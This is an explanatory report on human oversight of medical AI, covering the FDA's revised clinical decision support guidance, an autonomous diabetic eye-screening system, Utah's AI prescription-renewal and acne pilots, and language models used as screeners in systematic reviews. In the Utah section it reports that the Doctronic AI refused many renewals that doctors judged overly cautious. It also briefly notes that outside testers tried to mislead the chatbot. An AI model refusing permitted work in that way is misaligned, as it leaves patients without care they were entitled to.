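The FDA first published a final interpretation of the four conditions in September 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that the interpretation added requirements with no clear basis in the statute and held back useful software. The FDA issued a revised version on January 6, 2026, and a corrected one on January 29.

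| Subject | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the third condition, so the software is a device | Still fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| A risk score for a specific disease | Fails the third condition | Can qualify for the same non-enforcement |
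| Urgent decisions | Fail the third and fourth conditions | Fail the fourth condition |
| Automation bias | Discussed under the third condition; more likely with a single output or an urgent decision | Discussed under the fourth condition; more likely with an urgent decision |
| Explanation of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in detail that suits the user, which could include the logic or methods |
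| Medical information | The kind that professionals normally discuss in a clinical conversation | Information used in the patient's care, even if professionals don't commonly discuss it, provided that accepted sources support its relevance |

The change for single recommendations is the most important. The FDA has adopted a policy of not enforcing device requirements for this software, but the software is still legally a device, and the FDA could reverse the policy without any action by Congress. The change for risk scores follows from this one. In 2022 the FDA treated any score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements for software such as a program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

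The change makes little difference for urgent decisions. Urgent software used to fail two conditions and now fails one, but failing even one makes it a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a webinar for the FDA, confirmed that urgency still counts under the fourth condition. In their examples, an alarm for stroke or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) remains a device, as does the cardiovascular program if it predicts events in the next 24 hours.

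The move caused some confusion because the revised guidance still said in at least one place that urgent software fails the third condition. The National Law Review noticed this and suggested that it might be an oversight. The January 29 correction deleted the wording, according to the revision history that Innolitics reproduces.

The deciding factor here is how soon the doctor must act, and a serious decision is not always urgent. Software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant can qualify for non-enforcement, but software that predicts death during the operation, so that the team can respond at once, cannot. This makes sense if the purpose is to give the doctor time to think, but software used for less urgent decisions about a lung transplant or a cancer drug then gets less scrutiny from the regulator than the consequences of a mistake might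 justify.

The FDA also dropped its 2022 claim about automation bias that people may be more likely to accept a single answer than to accept one item from a list without considering the alternatives. The revised guidance still defines automation bias and describes commission and omission errors. The dropped claim was plausible, though the FDA supported it with only a 2004 conference paper on time-critical systems. A list is not reliable protection, since a doctor can take the first item.

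The new wording on the method is also looser. Makers once had to summarise the software's logic but can now describe its general approach. One example given is "AI/ML techniques", a phrase that also appeared in the 2022 version. A doctor can learn from that phrase what kind of software she is using, but it doesn't help her decide whether a particular recommendation is wrong. However, the FDA still recommends describing the data and the clinical validation results, and it now adds that the description should be enough for the user to understand the basis of the recommendation.

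### One antibiotic under both versions

The FDA's example of software that proposes an antibiotic shows the effect of these changes. The software recommends one approved drug based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. It meets the first condition because it uses no images or signals. It meets the second because the patient's record counts as medical information. Suppose the maker also explains the software well enough to meet the fourth.

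Under the 2022 guidance, the software would count as a device because it recommends a single specific treatment, which fails the third condition. The maker could have avoided this by displaying a ranked list of three antibiotics, since the FDA accepted prioritised lists. The same calculation might still have put the same drug at the top. Whether software counted as a device therefore depended heavily on how it presented its answer.

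Under the 2026 guidance, the single recommendation still fails the third condition. But if only one antibiotic is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements. Two small changes to the product would bring it back under regulation:

- If it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose a bacterial infection, it would fail the first condition.
- If it were designed for a patient with suspected sepsis who needed treatment at once, it would presumably fail the fourth, as the sepsis alarm does.

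The National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether only one antibiotic is appropriate. For many infections, a doctor could reasonably choose between several drugs. On a strict reading, software that names just one of them would not qualify. On a looser reading, it qualifies whenever its own analysis rules out the alternatives.

The looser reading is circular, because the judgement the doctor is supposed to review includes whether the other antibiotics are unsuitable. If the software has wrongly excluded a better drug, she sees one confident answer and no sign that there was a choice. A maker could reduce this risk by listing the alternatives the software rejected and the reason for each, which would take little screen space.

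### What she could check in ten minutes

If the software shows everything the FDA recommends, a doctor with a ten-minute appointment can quickly confirm that it has the right symptoms, hospital stays and previous prescriptions. She can ask about allergies, which are not among the inputs in the FDA's example. If the software cites a treatment guideline, she can probably find the relevant passage and see whether the patient fits it.

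The doctor can't easily check whether the software gave the right weight to an earlier course of antibiotics, whether its data reflect resistance among local bacteria, or whether its developers left out an important study. To find such errors, she would have to redo much of the analysis. A doctor reviewing the software's reasoning this way should be fairly good at catching wrong or missing patient information, but much worse at catching a wrong conclusion drawn from correct information.

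Software that matches patients to a published guideline is therefore easier to review than software that learned from past cases. In one of the FDA's examples of acceptable software, a program suggests treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, so the doctor can follow each step. A doctor using a statistical model may learn which variables mattered most and how the model performed in a trial, but she can't tell from either whether it is right about a particular patient.

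The doctor using the chemotherapy program has the full study reports but is unlikely to read several of them before each decision, so giving her more to read does not ensure that she can check the program's reasoning. The FDA advises makers to avoid overloading users and to put the information most relevant to the decision first. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the maker to choose which parts of the reasoning a busy doctor will actually see.

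### Whether anyone has to look

Neither version of the guidance requires the doctor to check anything. The fourth condition concerns the maker's purpose and the information the maker provides. If every doctor accepted the antibiotic without opening the explanation, that alone would not show that the software failed the condition, although it might cast doubt on what the maker intended.

Some of the FDA's examples come closer to a duty to check. One program turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary for the report and proposes a diagnosis. The FDA says a professional should review, revise and finalise the draft. But this describes the maker's intended use, and a radiologist could still finalise the report after only glancing at the draft. If the program analysed the image itself, it would be a device.

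According to Innolitics, the FDA's guidance says developers may in some cases need usability testing to see whether their software meets the fourth condition. Such a test could show whether doctors find and understand the explanation, and whether they notice when the recommendation is wrong. In the guidance, the FDA does not ask developers to test whether doctors notice errors, and it sets no minimum share that they must catch.

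Medical associations place the duty to check AI outputs on the doctor. The World Medical Association's general assembly adopted the *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) in Porto. The statement defines a "physician-in-the-loop" principle, under which a licensed physician "must review and retain final authority over all AI outputs" before they affect a patient's care. This requires one human check in every case, whether or not the software counts as a medical device. The statement is a professional standard without the force of law.

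The World Medical Association's statement is also stricter than American law about who does the checking. The FDA's definition of a health professional includes nurses, pharmacists, dentists and several others. The Association insists on a physician, and says that when a team provides the care, the other licensed professionals should be "adequately consulted". For an antibiotic, a pharmacist might be the better checker, and the statement gives no evidence that physicians catch more of an AI's errors than other professionals.

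The statement is not entirely consistent about autonomy. Its preamble allows AI to work independently on specific, well-defined tasks if humans remain accountable. A hospital that lets DERM discharge patients before any doctor has seen the case is not following the physician-in-the-loop definition, but the preamble could permit this if someone at the hospital answered for the results. The statement also warns against unnecessary mental load on physicians, and reviewing every output of a busy system could easily create that load.

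Other statements from the profession are more general. In June 2026 the American Medical Association adopted policies to keep AI under physician oversight, and its chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment", according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards for data, digital health*, a joint statement to the World Health Assembly by the World Medical Association and bodies representing other health professions, says that AI must support the relationship between patient and professional and not replace it. These statements do not make clear whether a doctor must look at each output or only supervise the system as a whole.

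The provisions fall into the groups below, which also include the American Medical Association's billing class for assistive software. That class requires a professional to interpret the results.

| Duty | Provisions |
|---|---|
| A professional must be able to verify the output | The fourth US condition, under both versions of the FDA's guidance; the World Medical Association's call for outputs that doctors can understand, question and override |
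| A professional must verify the output | The World Medical Association's physician-in-the-loop principle; the billing class for assistive software |
| A second professional must verify it | None |

The World Medical Association comes closest to requiring a second check. It demands "additional safeguards and oversight" in life-and-death decisions when nobody can fully explain the AI's output. A hospital could meet this demand by asking another doctor to review the case, but the statement doesn't specify this. In the antibiotic example, ordinary care already involves a second human, the pharmacist, who may notice a problem before dispensing the drug. But she may have only the prescription and not know that software suggested it.

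### Who answers for the errors

A serious objection to regulating software more lightly because doctors can review its reasoning is that this makes doctors responsible for catching errors without any evidence that they can. In the experiments described earlier, trained doctors often followed wrong advice, even when it came with explanations. A maker can provide all the recommended information, avoid device regulation, and then, after a harmful mistake, point out that the doctor was free to disagree.

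The World Medical Association states that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the physician, but also that liability should be shared in proportion to each party's role and should not fall on one party by default. These principles are compatible if "final" means that the physician makes the decision and the developer still answers for defects. But a court or insurer that knew only that a physician had reviewed the output might put most of the blame on her.

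Critics reply that regulating every advisory tool as a device would delay useful ones. Brad Thompson, a lawyer who specialises in regulation, criticised the 2022 guidance for this reason. BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software as counter to intent* reports that he called the guidance's test for urgent decisions an addition to the statute, and one of several features that effectively handcuffed developers and the doctors who use their products. The statute does not mention urgency, but a doctor who has no time to review the basis of a recommendation can't review it independently, so the test fits the fourth condition better than it fitted the third.

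Delaying software can harm patients because doctors make mistakes without it too. In an invented example, an antibiotic program is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 cases, and doctors accept all its correct recommendations and catch 40% of the wrong ones. Patients then receive 30 wrong prescriptions. If the same doctors would have written 80 wrong prescriptions on their own, delaying the program causes 50 more errors per 1,000 cases. If they would have written only 20, using the program adds 10. The program could satisfy the fourth condition equally well in both situations.

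The argument therefore depends on how doctors perform with and without the program, which the fourth condition does not require anyone to measure. Device regulation would not automatically provide that evidence either, because a study of the software alone does not measure how many of its errors a doctor will catch. The case for light regulation is strongest for tools such as reminders and guideline matching, where a doctor can see all the reasoning and an error is usually easy to spot, and weaker for a model that gives one answer based on a pattern in past cases.

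The exemption does not cover software that meets the criteria for the highest-risk class of device. The FDA also notes that, after giving notice and taking comments, the health secretary can remove the exemption from a program that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse consequences for health. Exempting software lets useful tools reach doctors sooner, but the government has to foresee the harm or learn about it before it can remove the exemption.

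A sensible middle course would be to test how well doctors review a program's recommendations before the program is released, without requiring full device clearance. The maker of the antibiotic program could give doctors a set of cases, some with wrong recommendations, and compare their prescriptions with those of doctors working without the program. The trial in Pakistan did something similar. A test that small would give only a rough estimate, but it would show whether doctors caught most of the errors or hardly any.

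Hospitals could then monitor the program's ordinary use. The World Medical Association recommends tracking AI recommendations and how they relate to doctors' final decisions. If doctors accepted the program's choice of antibiotic 99% of the time, the program might be nearly always right, or the doctors might have stopped checking. The hospital could have a pharmacist choose a drug for a sample of these patients without seeing the program's answer, and investigate the cases where the choices differed.

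## Eye screening and prescribing without a doctor's check

The antibiotic program is designed for a doctor to read its advice. An American eye test for people with diabetes gives its results without a doctor's check, and Utah is trying to remove that check from some prescribing. The eye test went through a clinical trial before it could be sold, while Utah is collecting much of its evidence as patients use the systems.

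### A photograph with two possible answers

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, often before the patient notices any change in sight. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, screens for it in an ordinary doctor's office. A member of staff takes two photographs of each retina, and the software checks their quality and prompts staff to retake any it can't use. It then recommends referral to an eye specialist if it detects more than mild retinopathy, or another test in 12 months if it doesn't. A patient whose photographs remain unusable gets no result and needs an ordinary eye examination.

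In April 2018 the FDA authorised the system for adults aged 22 and over who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It was the first device the agency had allowed to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image or the result.

After a positive result, a specialist examines the eye before anyone treats it. Nobody checks a negative result, so if the software misses the disease, the mistake goes unnoticed until the next test or until the patient's sight gets worse.

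The FDA relied on a trial by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They recruited 900 people at ten American primary care sites, where ordinary staff took the photographs after brief training. The researchers checked the software's results against grades from a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin rather than a local doctor's judgement. Certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of the retina's layers for the centre, which graded them without seeing the software's results.

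The software gave a result for 819 of the 852 people with a usable reference grading, or 96.1%. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, after adjusting for the trial's deliberate recruitment of people at higher risk. In the raw counts, it detected 173 of 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. Of the 581 people told to come back in a year, 25 (about one in 23) had disease that the software should have referred. Abràmoff founded the company that made the system and paid for the trial, but this is less of a worry because an outside reading centre supplied the reference gradings, rather than the company's own doctors.

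### Missed disease and missed appointments

Performance can differ between a trial and ordinary practice. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Device for the Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in a Primary Care Setting* (Verbraak, Abràmoff and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of the system in Dutch primary care. The system detected 79% of people with more than mild retinopathy and everyone whose disease threatened their sight. The second result is reassuring, but few patients had sight-threatening disease, so the true sensitivity for that group could have been as low as 77%.

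The best argument for accepting such misses is that many patients never have the specialist examination that the software replaces. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, either to have the AI test during a clinic visit or to receive a referral to an eye specialist and some education about why it mattered. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group.

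The 100% is partly due to the study's design, since the patients were already at the clinic when staff offered the test. The follow-up rate is more informative. Of the young people the AI referred, 64% saw a specialist, almost three times the rate in the other group. This may be because a result about one's own eyes is more persuasive than general advice.

Suppose 100 patients have retinopathy that needs a specialist. With a sensitivity of 87%, the software refers 87 of them, and if 64% of those attend, 56 reach a specialist. If a clinic instead refers everyone and 22% attend, 22 reach one. On these figures, the software gets more than twice as many patients to a specialist, even though it misses 13 cases. Referring everyone would work better only if more than about 56% of patients attended.

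The sensitivity in this calculation comes from adults, and the attendance rate comes from young people at one centre who were below the age for which the FDA had authorised the system, so a clinic should use its own figures. But the calculation shows why the FDA's decision was reasonable even though one negative result in 23 was wrong, and why a health service whose patients nearly all attend has much less to gain. The AI would also refer 31 patients who would not go, compared with 13 it would miss, so a clinic might prevent more blindness by telephoning those 31 than by having someone recheck the negative results.

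### Utah's program for renewing medicines

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it waive state rules temporarily so that companies can test AI products. The office signed its first prescribing agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, a company that offers medical advice through a chatbot, and the two announced the program in January 2026. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how a prescription renewal works.

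A patient proves her identity and photographs an old prescription label or the pill bottle. The system checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Its chatbot asks whether the medicine still works and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must pass complicated cases to a doctor, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point.

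The system can renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs, but it can't start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. A mistake could do far more harm with some of the 191 drugs than with others. The list includes cetirizine, which treats allergies, but also apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

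The agreement removes the doctor's check in three stages. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes Nolla Health's later acne pilot, which follows the same pattern with smaller numbers.

| What the doctor does | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before the system issues it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
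| Reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, reviewed daily |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | A sample, weekly |

Only the first stage is a single human check, because in the second the patient may have collected or even taken the medicine before the doctor reviews the prescription. The second stage can still limit the harm from a mistake if the doctor's review comes soon afterwards, and for an acne cream a daily review is probably soon enough.

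It is not entirely clear how many cases will be reviewed in Doctronic's second stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a review of every case.

### The first five months

In May 2026, while doctors were still approving every renewal, Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. Either the first or the second doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

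The 97% is biased in the system's favour because the second review could only raise the score. If the first doctor objected to the AI's decision, a second doctor could overrule her, but if she approved it, nobody checked whether she had missed a mistake. In a fair review, the second doctor would also have received some of the approved cases, without being told which they were.

Even so, the second doctor supported the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, which suggests many of the first doctor's objections reflected ordinary differences between doctors. Neither doctor was satisfied with the remaining 3%. Without the check, the system would have issued all of these renewals, though a request for more information does not mean the renewal would have harmed anyone.

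Before the pilot, the AI had appeared to agree with clinicians more often. Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and a state spokesperson gave the press a figure of more than 99%, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Both of the company's founders helped write the study. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing long-term medicines, so the 99.2% was not a good forecast of the pilot's results.

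The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Doctors considered 69% of these refusals appropriate and the rest overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That could save doctors up to nine unnecessary referrals per 100 requests, but the AI could also approve some of the 19 it was right to refuse.

The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic and were judging a decision the AI had already made, so the agreement rates may partly reflect deference. Nobody has reported how often two doctors would agree about the same renewals without the AI, so it is hard to say whether 91% is good. The state has since started an independent review, which would be most useful if its doctors decided each case before learning what the AI had done.

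### What a run without errors proves

If a doctor reviews the first 100 cases and finds nothing seriously wrong, the system could still have a serious error rate of nearly 3%. Let p be the true rate. The chance that n independent cases contain no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the error rate p at which the chance of seeing no errors in n cases falls to 5%. It is roughly 3 divided by n. At any higher rate, n cases would produce at least one error more than 95% of the time.

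This assumes the reviewer would have recognised every error. If she would have recognised only a share s of them, the bound rises to about 3/(n × s). The last column uses s = 60%, the share of DERM's missed cancers that a professional's review might catch, based on NICE's figures.

| Cases with no serious error found | Upper bound if the reviewer recognises every error | Upper bound if she recognises 60% |
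|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.40% |

One hundred cases without a serious error are enough to rule out a serious error rate of one in ten, but not one in fifty. Whether this is good enough depends on the number of patients and how much harm an error could do. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year. If 20,000 did, even a rate of 0.24% would mean 48 serious errors. The true rate could be far lower than the bound, or zero.

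A single serious error would raise the bound after 100 cases from 3% to about 4.7%. The state would then have to decide whether to continue, but Doctronic's agreement gives no score that the system must reach before the next stage begins. It lists only what the company must measure at each stage, such as how often doctors agree with the AI. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that the first stage must show "consistent safety" but does not define the term.

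The cases must also resemble those that come later. Early users may be younger, healthier or more comfortable with technology than later users, and a dangerous combination of drugs may not occur among the first 250 patients. If one patient renews several medicines, those cases are not independent. Counting patients, as both pilots do, avoids some of this problem but doesn't guarantee enough experience with each drug. With 250 patients and 191 drugs, many drugs would come up once or never.

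The software also has to stay the same. Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates and for training the AI on clinical outcomes. If the company tuned the system to approve more requests, 250 clean cases from the old version would provide little evidence about the additional approvals. The cautious course would be to restart the count for the kinds of request the change affects.

Sampling in the last stage can't make up for a short first stage. Suppose the system issues 1,000 renewals a month and two are seriously wrong. If doctors review a random 5%, they have about a 10% chance of seeing either error that month. Over a year, they have a 71% chance of seeing at least one of the 24 errors. They would probably see only one or two, and patients would already have received all 24 prescriptions. Random samples are good for estimating an error rate over time. To catch individual errors,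 doctors would do better to focus on risky drugs and patients with several conditions, and keep a smaller random sample for the estimate.

### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla's pilot goes further than Doctronic's, because the AI chooses a treatment that no doctor has prescribed for the patient. Adults in Utah upload photos of their face and answer questions, and the AI selects from treatment pathways that the company has approved. It can't prescribe tablets or treat severe acne.

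The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, the doctor would disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions. The calculation above therefore makes sense only for serious errors, which the doctor must distinguish from ordinary differences of opinion. Ideally, she would have a written definition of a serious error before she starts, because she may be tempted to call a mistake minor if a serious one would delay the next stage.

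The acne pilot has the bolder task but the shorter first stage, probably because less can go wrong. Most mistakes with an acne cream cause irritation or leave the acne untreated, and the patient can stop using it, while a wrong renewal of apixaban could cause a fatal bleed. In the inequality for when a check is worth making, H is much smaller for the cream, so a less certain error rate can be acceptable. The harm could be greater if a patient's spots are not acne. The company hopes that using the AI for routine cases will free dermatologists to see people at risk of skin cancer, but that depends on the AI recognising which cases are not routine, and 100 patients are unlikely to include many difficult ones.

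Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. He knows the system well but has an interest in its success. Nolla's agreement allows the company to share de-identified patient data with state-approved outside auditors. An auditor who re-examined a sample of the first 100 cases could estimate how many errors the company's physicians miss.

### Why regulators accepted it

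The FDA and Utah relied on different evidence when they let AI systems work without a doctor's check, but each system has a narrow task and a short list of permitted answers. The eye test can only refer or rescreen, Doctronic can only renew what a doctor has already prescribed, and Nolla can only choose from a menu. This limits the damage from an error and makes it possible to test every kind of output, which nobody could do for a chatbot that gave open-ended medical advice.

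Each system can also hand over cases it can't deal with, and a human usually remains later in the process. For a positive eye test, this is the specialist. For Doctronic, it is the pharmacist, who must be told that an AI issued the renewal and can send it back to one of the company's doctors. Being told gives the pharmacist a reason to look more closely, which a pharmacist who unknowingly dispenses an antibiotic chosen by software doesn't have. But the pharmacist doesn't routinely see the whole conversation with the patient, and the notice may stop having any effect after several hundred unremarkable renewals.

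Utah relied heavily on its power to end the agreement with Doctronic, which either side can do at any time and for any reason. The company must also send monthly reports that include complaints and any harm it learns of. These terms protect patients only if someone discovers the harm. A patient who has a bleed may go to an emergency department whose staff have never heard of Doctronic, and a missed case of retinopathy may go unnoticed for years.

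The eye test and Utah's prescribing systems differ mainly in what they are compared with. Abràmoff's trial compared the eye software with gradings better than an ordinary doctor could produce, made without knowledge of the software's answer. Utah compares its systems mainly with doctors who have seen the AI's decision. The eye test therefore had stronger evidence before it was used unsupervised than the prescribing systems will have at the end of their first stage.

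### Who answers when no doctor has looked

If a doctor reviews an AI's output and negligently misses a mistake, the patient can sue the doctor. If no doctor has checked the output, the obvious party to sue is the company that made the system. Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore, has said that it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems should do the same, because it considered them best placed to manage the risk. A clinic would presumably still be liable for its own mistakes, such as testing someone who already had symptoms or failing to pass on a referral.

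Utah has written part of this principle into its agreements. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and requires the company to submit those terms to the state before launch. Doctronic's agreement preserves all legal remedies for patients the system harms and requires the company to cover claims against the state arising from the program.

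Utah's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for authorising renewals without a licence, or against a doctor who was only the named prescriber for a renewal. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state also promised not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company. Disciplining a doctor for a decision she never saw would be unfair, but the waiver leaves patients to rely mainly on lawsuits and on the state's power to end the pilot, and few people will sue over a minor reaction to a drug.

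Utah can waive only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises questions about whether the system is a medical device, whether it needs FDA review, and whether federal law lets an AI prescribe at all. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the renewal program, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That gives a company less assurance than an authorisation would, and a new administration or a serious accident could change the company's position.

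### The physicians' objections

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the state made it. The state refused the next day, arguing that the pilot was safe because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It also pointed out that the board's role was advisory.

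The state's answer was a fair reason to let the first stage continue. The board also worried that the AI would later authorise renewals without enough oversight. The state replied that the second stage would begin only if the first showed the system was safe. Under the state's plan, doctors would then review renewals soon after the system issued them, and later review a random sample. Those reviews can reveal a pattern of errors, but they come too late to stop a wrong renewal from reaching the pharmacy. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state and the board have since formed a joint working group, which gives the board a chance to influence the move to the second stage.

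Critics told Axios that the chatbot could miss warning signs that a physician would notice, and that patients with an addiction might manipulate it. Excluding controlled substances removes much of the risk of manipulation, but patients also have reasons to give false answers about other drugs, such as wanting to avoid a blood test. By April the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers who tried to mislead the system had found potential vulnerabilities, according to News From The States.

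A doctor with the patient's full record could check some of those answers. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to make access to the record a condition of the pilot, and weighed the advantages against the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. This is the right comparison for deciding whether the AI is worse than current practice. Doctronic similarly argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. However, a patient's own doctor may remember things about her that aren't in front of him, while the AI starts with no knowledge of her.

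Other physicians object in principle. Eric Bressman told the Associated Press that the state had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license" (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Supporters reply that the licensing laws are more than a century old and should accommodate new technology. The disagreement is partly about what a licence is for. A well-tested system could earn a narrow licence if the purpose is to certify competence at a task. But if a licence also makes its holder answerable to a profession, a company's insurance is only a partial substitute.

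The strongest reply to the objections is that some patients would otherwise go without treatment. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The company's video consultations cost $39, and Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fortune that a renewal almost always takes less than 30 minutes.

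Pavelle also told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and that difficulty getting the prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. Even if both figures are right, the AI could prevent only some of those deaths, because his figures include patients who can't afford the medicine. Drug Topics (2026) adds that the system may not suit people without internet access or technical confidence, and that many patients learn they have no refills left only when the pharmacy tells them. Some of the people with the least access to a doctor may therefore be among the least likely to use it.

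A randomised trial of the eye test showed that many more patients completed the examination. The two Utah pilots have no comparison groups, so they cannot show how many patients would otherwise have gone without their medicine. The state could find out by offering the service to a random half of eligible patients at a few clinics and comparing the two groups' days without medicine, side effects and hospital visits. If the AI prevented many gaps in treatment, the state could reasonably accept an occasional wrong renewal of a low-risk drug. If most users would have got the same renewal from their own doctor a few days later, the benefit would be mainly convenience, and removing the doctor's check for drugs such as apixaban would be hard to justify.

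## Systematic reviews of research: AI as one of two screeners

A systematic review gathers and assesses all the studies on a defined question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, using methods chosen in advance. Treatment guidelines are often based on these reviews. Reviewers search databases that may return thousands of records, discard most of them after reading the title and abstract (summary), and read the rest in full. Most organisations that produce reviews recommend that two people do this screening independently, much as two radiologists read a mammogram. Researchers are now testing whether a language model can replace one of the two people.

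A wrongly excluded study can lead to bad medical advice. Suppose five small trials favour a drug and one large trial finds that it does nothing. If a screener discards the large trial because its abstract is vague, the review may conclude that the drug works, and a guideline may recommend it. Readers are unlikely to notice the omission, since reviews don't usually list every rejected abstract.

After screening, reviewers extract data from each study, such as how many patients in each group had a stroke. They also judge its risk of bias, meaning whether flaws in its design could have distorted the result. These tasks need different checks from screening. A second person can compare an extracted number with the paper, or read the reasons for a judgement of bias and dispute them. But people can discover a wrongly excluded abstract only by reading it again or finding the study some other way.

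### What a second person adds

The best measurement of human screening comes from a randomised trial by Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*. They recruited 280 people through an online platform and randomly assigned each of them 100 abstracts on either a drug or a public health topic. They then compared the participants' 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts with two published reviews. One screener missed 13% of the relevant studies (sensitivity 86.6%). *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* reports that two screeners missed 3% (sensitivity 97.5%) and that single screening takes about 60% less time.

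If two screeners' misses were fully independent, both would miss 1.8% of the relevant studies. The actual figure was close to that, at 2.5%, which means the second screener caught about 81% of what the first had missed. The pairs in the Berlin experiments did much worse. However, the trial randomised people to abstracts, not to working alone or in pairs. The result for two screeners seems to have been calculated from decisions that people made separately, so nobody had a partner to rely on.

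*Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt et al., 2019) found that experienced people screening alone missed a median of 3% of studies, while less experienced people missed 13%. One of the less experienced reviewers missed 58% in one set. Missed studies do not always change a review's conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites one evaluation in which missed studies substantially changed the conclusions in three of six screenings, and another in which they changed nothing.

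### Language models as screeners

The best results come from otto-SR, a system that Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. On 32,357 records from five reviews, it found 96.7% of the relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers. Both wrongly kept about 2% of the irrelevant records.

Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to redo and update 12 Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original searches. Two people checked the output, and in the new analyses a result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. The system's part of the work took two days, whereas many reviews take over a year.

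Other models have done worse. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, two models run on the reviewers' own computers found only 67.5% and 80% of the relevant studies. A high percentage can also be misleading if the model keeps nearly every paper. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on earlier models. The most sensitive prompt found 98.8% of relevant papers but excluded only 8.7% of irrelevant ones, which would have saved about one week in a 67-week project.

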